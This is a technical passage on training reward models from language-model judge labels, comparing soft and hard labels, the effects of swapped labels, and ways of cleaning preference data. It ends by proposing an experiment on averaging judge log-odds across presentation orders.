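Soft targets sometimes did better than hard ones. With identity preference optimization, a related method that uses a squared loss, soft targets won 81.9% of comparisons on harmless dialogue, hard targets won 80.4%, and the weighted version won 87.2%.

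PaLM 2 L supplied the labels and also graded the results, again in both orders, so these win rates measure how well each loss trained the model to produce responses it prefers. Every method used the same simple average, so the experiment compares ways of using the labels and doesn't test whether the log-odds mean would have made better ones.

### Hard and soft labels for reasoning steps

More recent evidence comes from process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model finish the solution eight times from a given step to estimate whether that step was correct. The soft label was the share of attempts that reached the right answer, and the hard label counted the step as correct if any attempt did.

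With 3 million examples, hard and soft labels gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the 1.5 million examples on which a language-model judge agreed about where the first error was. On this cleaner data, models trained on hard labels did substantially better at choosing the best of eight solutions and at locating errors. The researchers attribute the earlier similarity to noise that hid the difference. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so labeling a correct step 0.6 only makes it harder to distinguish from a wrong one.

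Averaging over presentation orders has a similar drawback, since it can lower the label of a clearly better response. But it is often uncertain which of two good responses is preferable, and a soft label can then be the right target. The experiment also used a cross-entropy loss for hard labels and a squared loss for soft labels, so the loss may explain part of the difference. Its hard labels are also quite different from labels binarised at one half, because a step counted as "correct" if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. Raising that threshold made the results worse.

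In *AURORA*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) had a judge assess reasoning steps with three different prompts. They took the majority verdict over several runs of each prompt, then averaged these verdicts across the prompts. Measured against human annotations, the averaged labels were more accurate than those from any single prompt, while combining the prompts into hard labels brought little improvement.

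Averaging over prompts is similar to averaging over orders because both preserve some record of disagreement. However, this test measured the accuracy of the labels themselves. Tan and colleagues trained their reward model on the averaged labels and report no matching model trained on hard labels. The result is evidence that the soft value contains information worth keeping, but it doesn't show whether a reward model uses that information well.

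### How reward models tolerate swapped labels

The expected label in the running example is the same as if someone had randomly reversed 17% of the labels from a judge with no order effect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how such reversals affect reward models. Wu swapped the winner and loser in up to half of 160,800 human-labelled pairs, then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) as reward models.

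Swapping about 16% of the labels halved DeBERTa's average reward gap between winners and losers, and swapping about 33% halved Gemma's. Accuracy changed far less. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and it remained above 61% with 30% swapped. A developer who compared label types by accuracy alone could therefore miss a large drop in the reward gap.

Some of that loss follows from the labels. If 16% of the labels are wrong, even a certain win has an expected label of 0.84, which supports a reward gap of 1.66. But swapping labels also changed what the models learned. The correlation between a response's length and its DeBERTa score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped, so length had more influence when the labels carried less information about quality.

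Wu also tested best-of-N selection on 200 prompts, with up to 64 responses to each, using the reward model trained on clean labels as the standard. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%. Shrinking all rewards uniformly doesn't change which response is selected, so this decline must come from changes in how the reward models ranked responses.

Averaged labels should do less damage than random swaps at the same rate, because each one still favours the better response under the order-effect model. In Wu's most dramatic result, reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This result applies least to averaging, which also affects close pairs most but weakens their labels instead of reversing them. For the judge in the running example, the equivalent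 rate of random swaps on the closest pairs is about 20%, whereas Wu's experiment reversed all the selected pairs.

### An experiment that could decide

No published study seems to have compared otherwise identical reward models trained on the simple average and on the log-odds mean. Filtered and averaged labels also lack a direct comparison. Similarly, Wang and colleagues, in their work on judgment distributions, note that an earlier project trained a model on a judge's pairwise probabilities without comparing the result with training on the judge's written verdicts.

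The nearest benchmark is *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), which compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets, each time training Llama3-8B with DPO and scoring its responses with a separate reward model. In one method, GPT-4o scored both responses in each pair, and Yeh and Li either removed or reversed any label that contradicted its scores. Compared with no cleaning, removing these labels raised the average reward-model score on three of the four datasets, while reversing them lowered it on all four. The best results on every dataset came from removing pairs when a majority of six reward models disagreed with the label.

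This favours dropping doubtful pairs over trusting a single judge's correction. But GPT-4o judged each pair in only one random order, so some of its disagreements may have been caused by the order. None of the 13 methods used an averaged label.

A direct test could start with a judge that has almost no order effect, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Researchers would collect its log-odds for about 50,000 pairs, then add an artificial order effect b to one reading and subtract it from the other. The log-odds mean would recover the original preference exactly, so any difference between the trained models would come from the labels, not the judge's quality. In one version b would be 1.5 for every pair, and in another it would be 0.3 for some tasks and 2 for others.

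From the same readings, the researchers would train reward models on five sets of labels:

- the simple average
- the simple average with its log-odds multiplied by a constant, so that their typical size matches that of the log-odds mean
- the log-odds mean
- the binarised average
- verdicts drawn at random in each order, keeping only pairs on which they agree

The filtered set would be smaller, so a reward model would also need to be trained on the simple-average labels for only the pairs that the filter kept. Each reward model would be used to train language models at several values of β, because a single value would favour whichever labels happened to suit it. People would then compare the language models at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Distinguishing a true win rate of 53% from 50% takes about 2,200 human comparisons, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

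If only the overall scale matters, the first three sets should perform equally well at equal KL divergence, with either version of b. If uneven shrinkage matters, the log-odds mean should outperform the rescaled average when b differs between tasks. The advantage should be largest on prompts where the reward model must weigh qualities it learned from different tasks. Repeating the experiment with a judge that reasons before answering would test the log-odds mean where it is weakest, on probabilities very close to 0 or 1.
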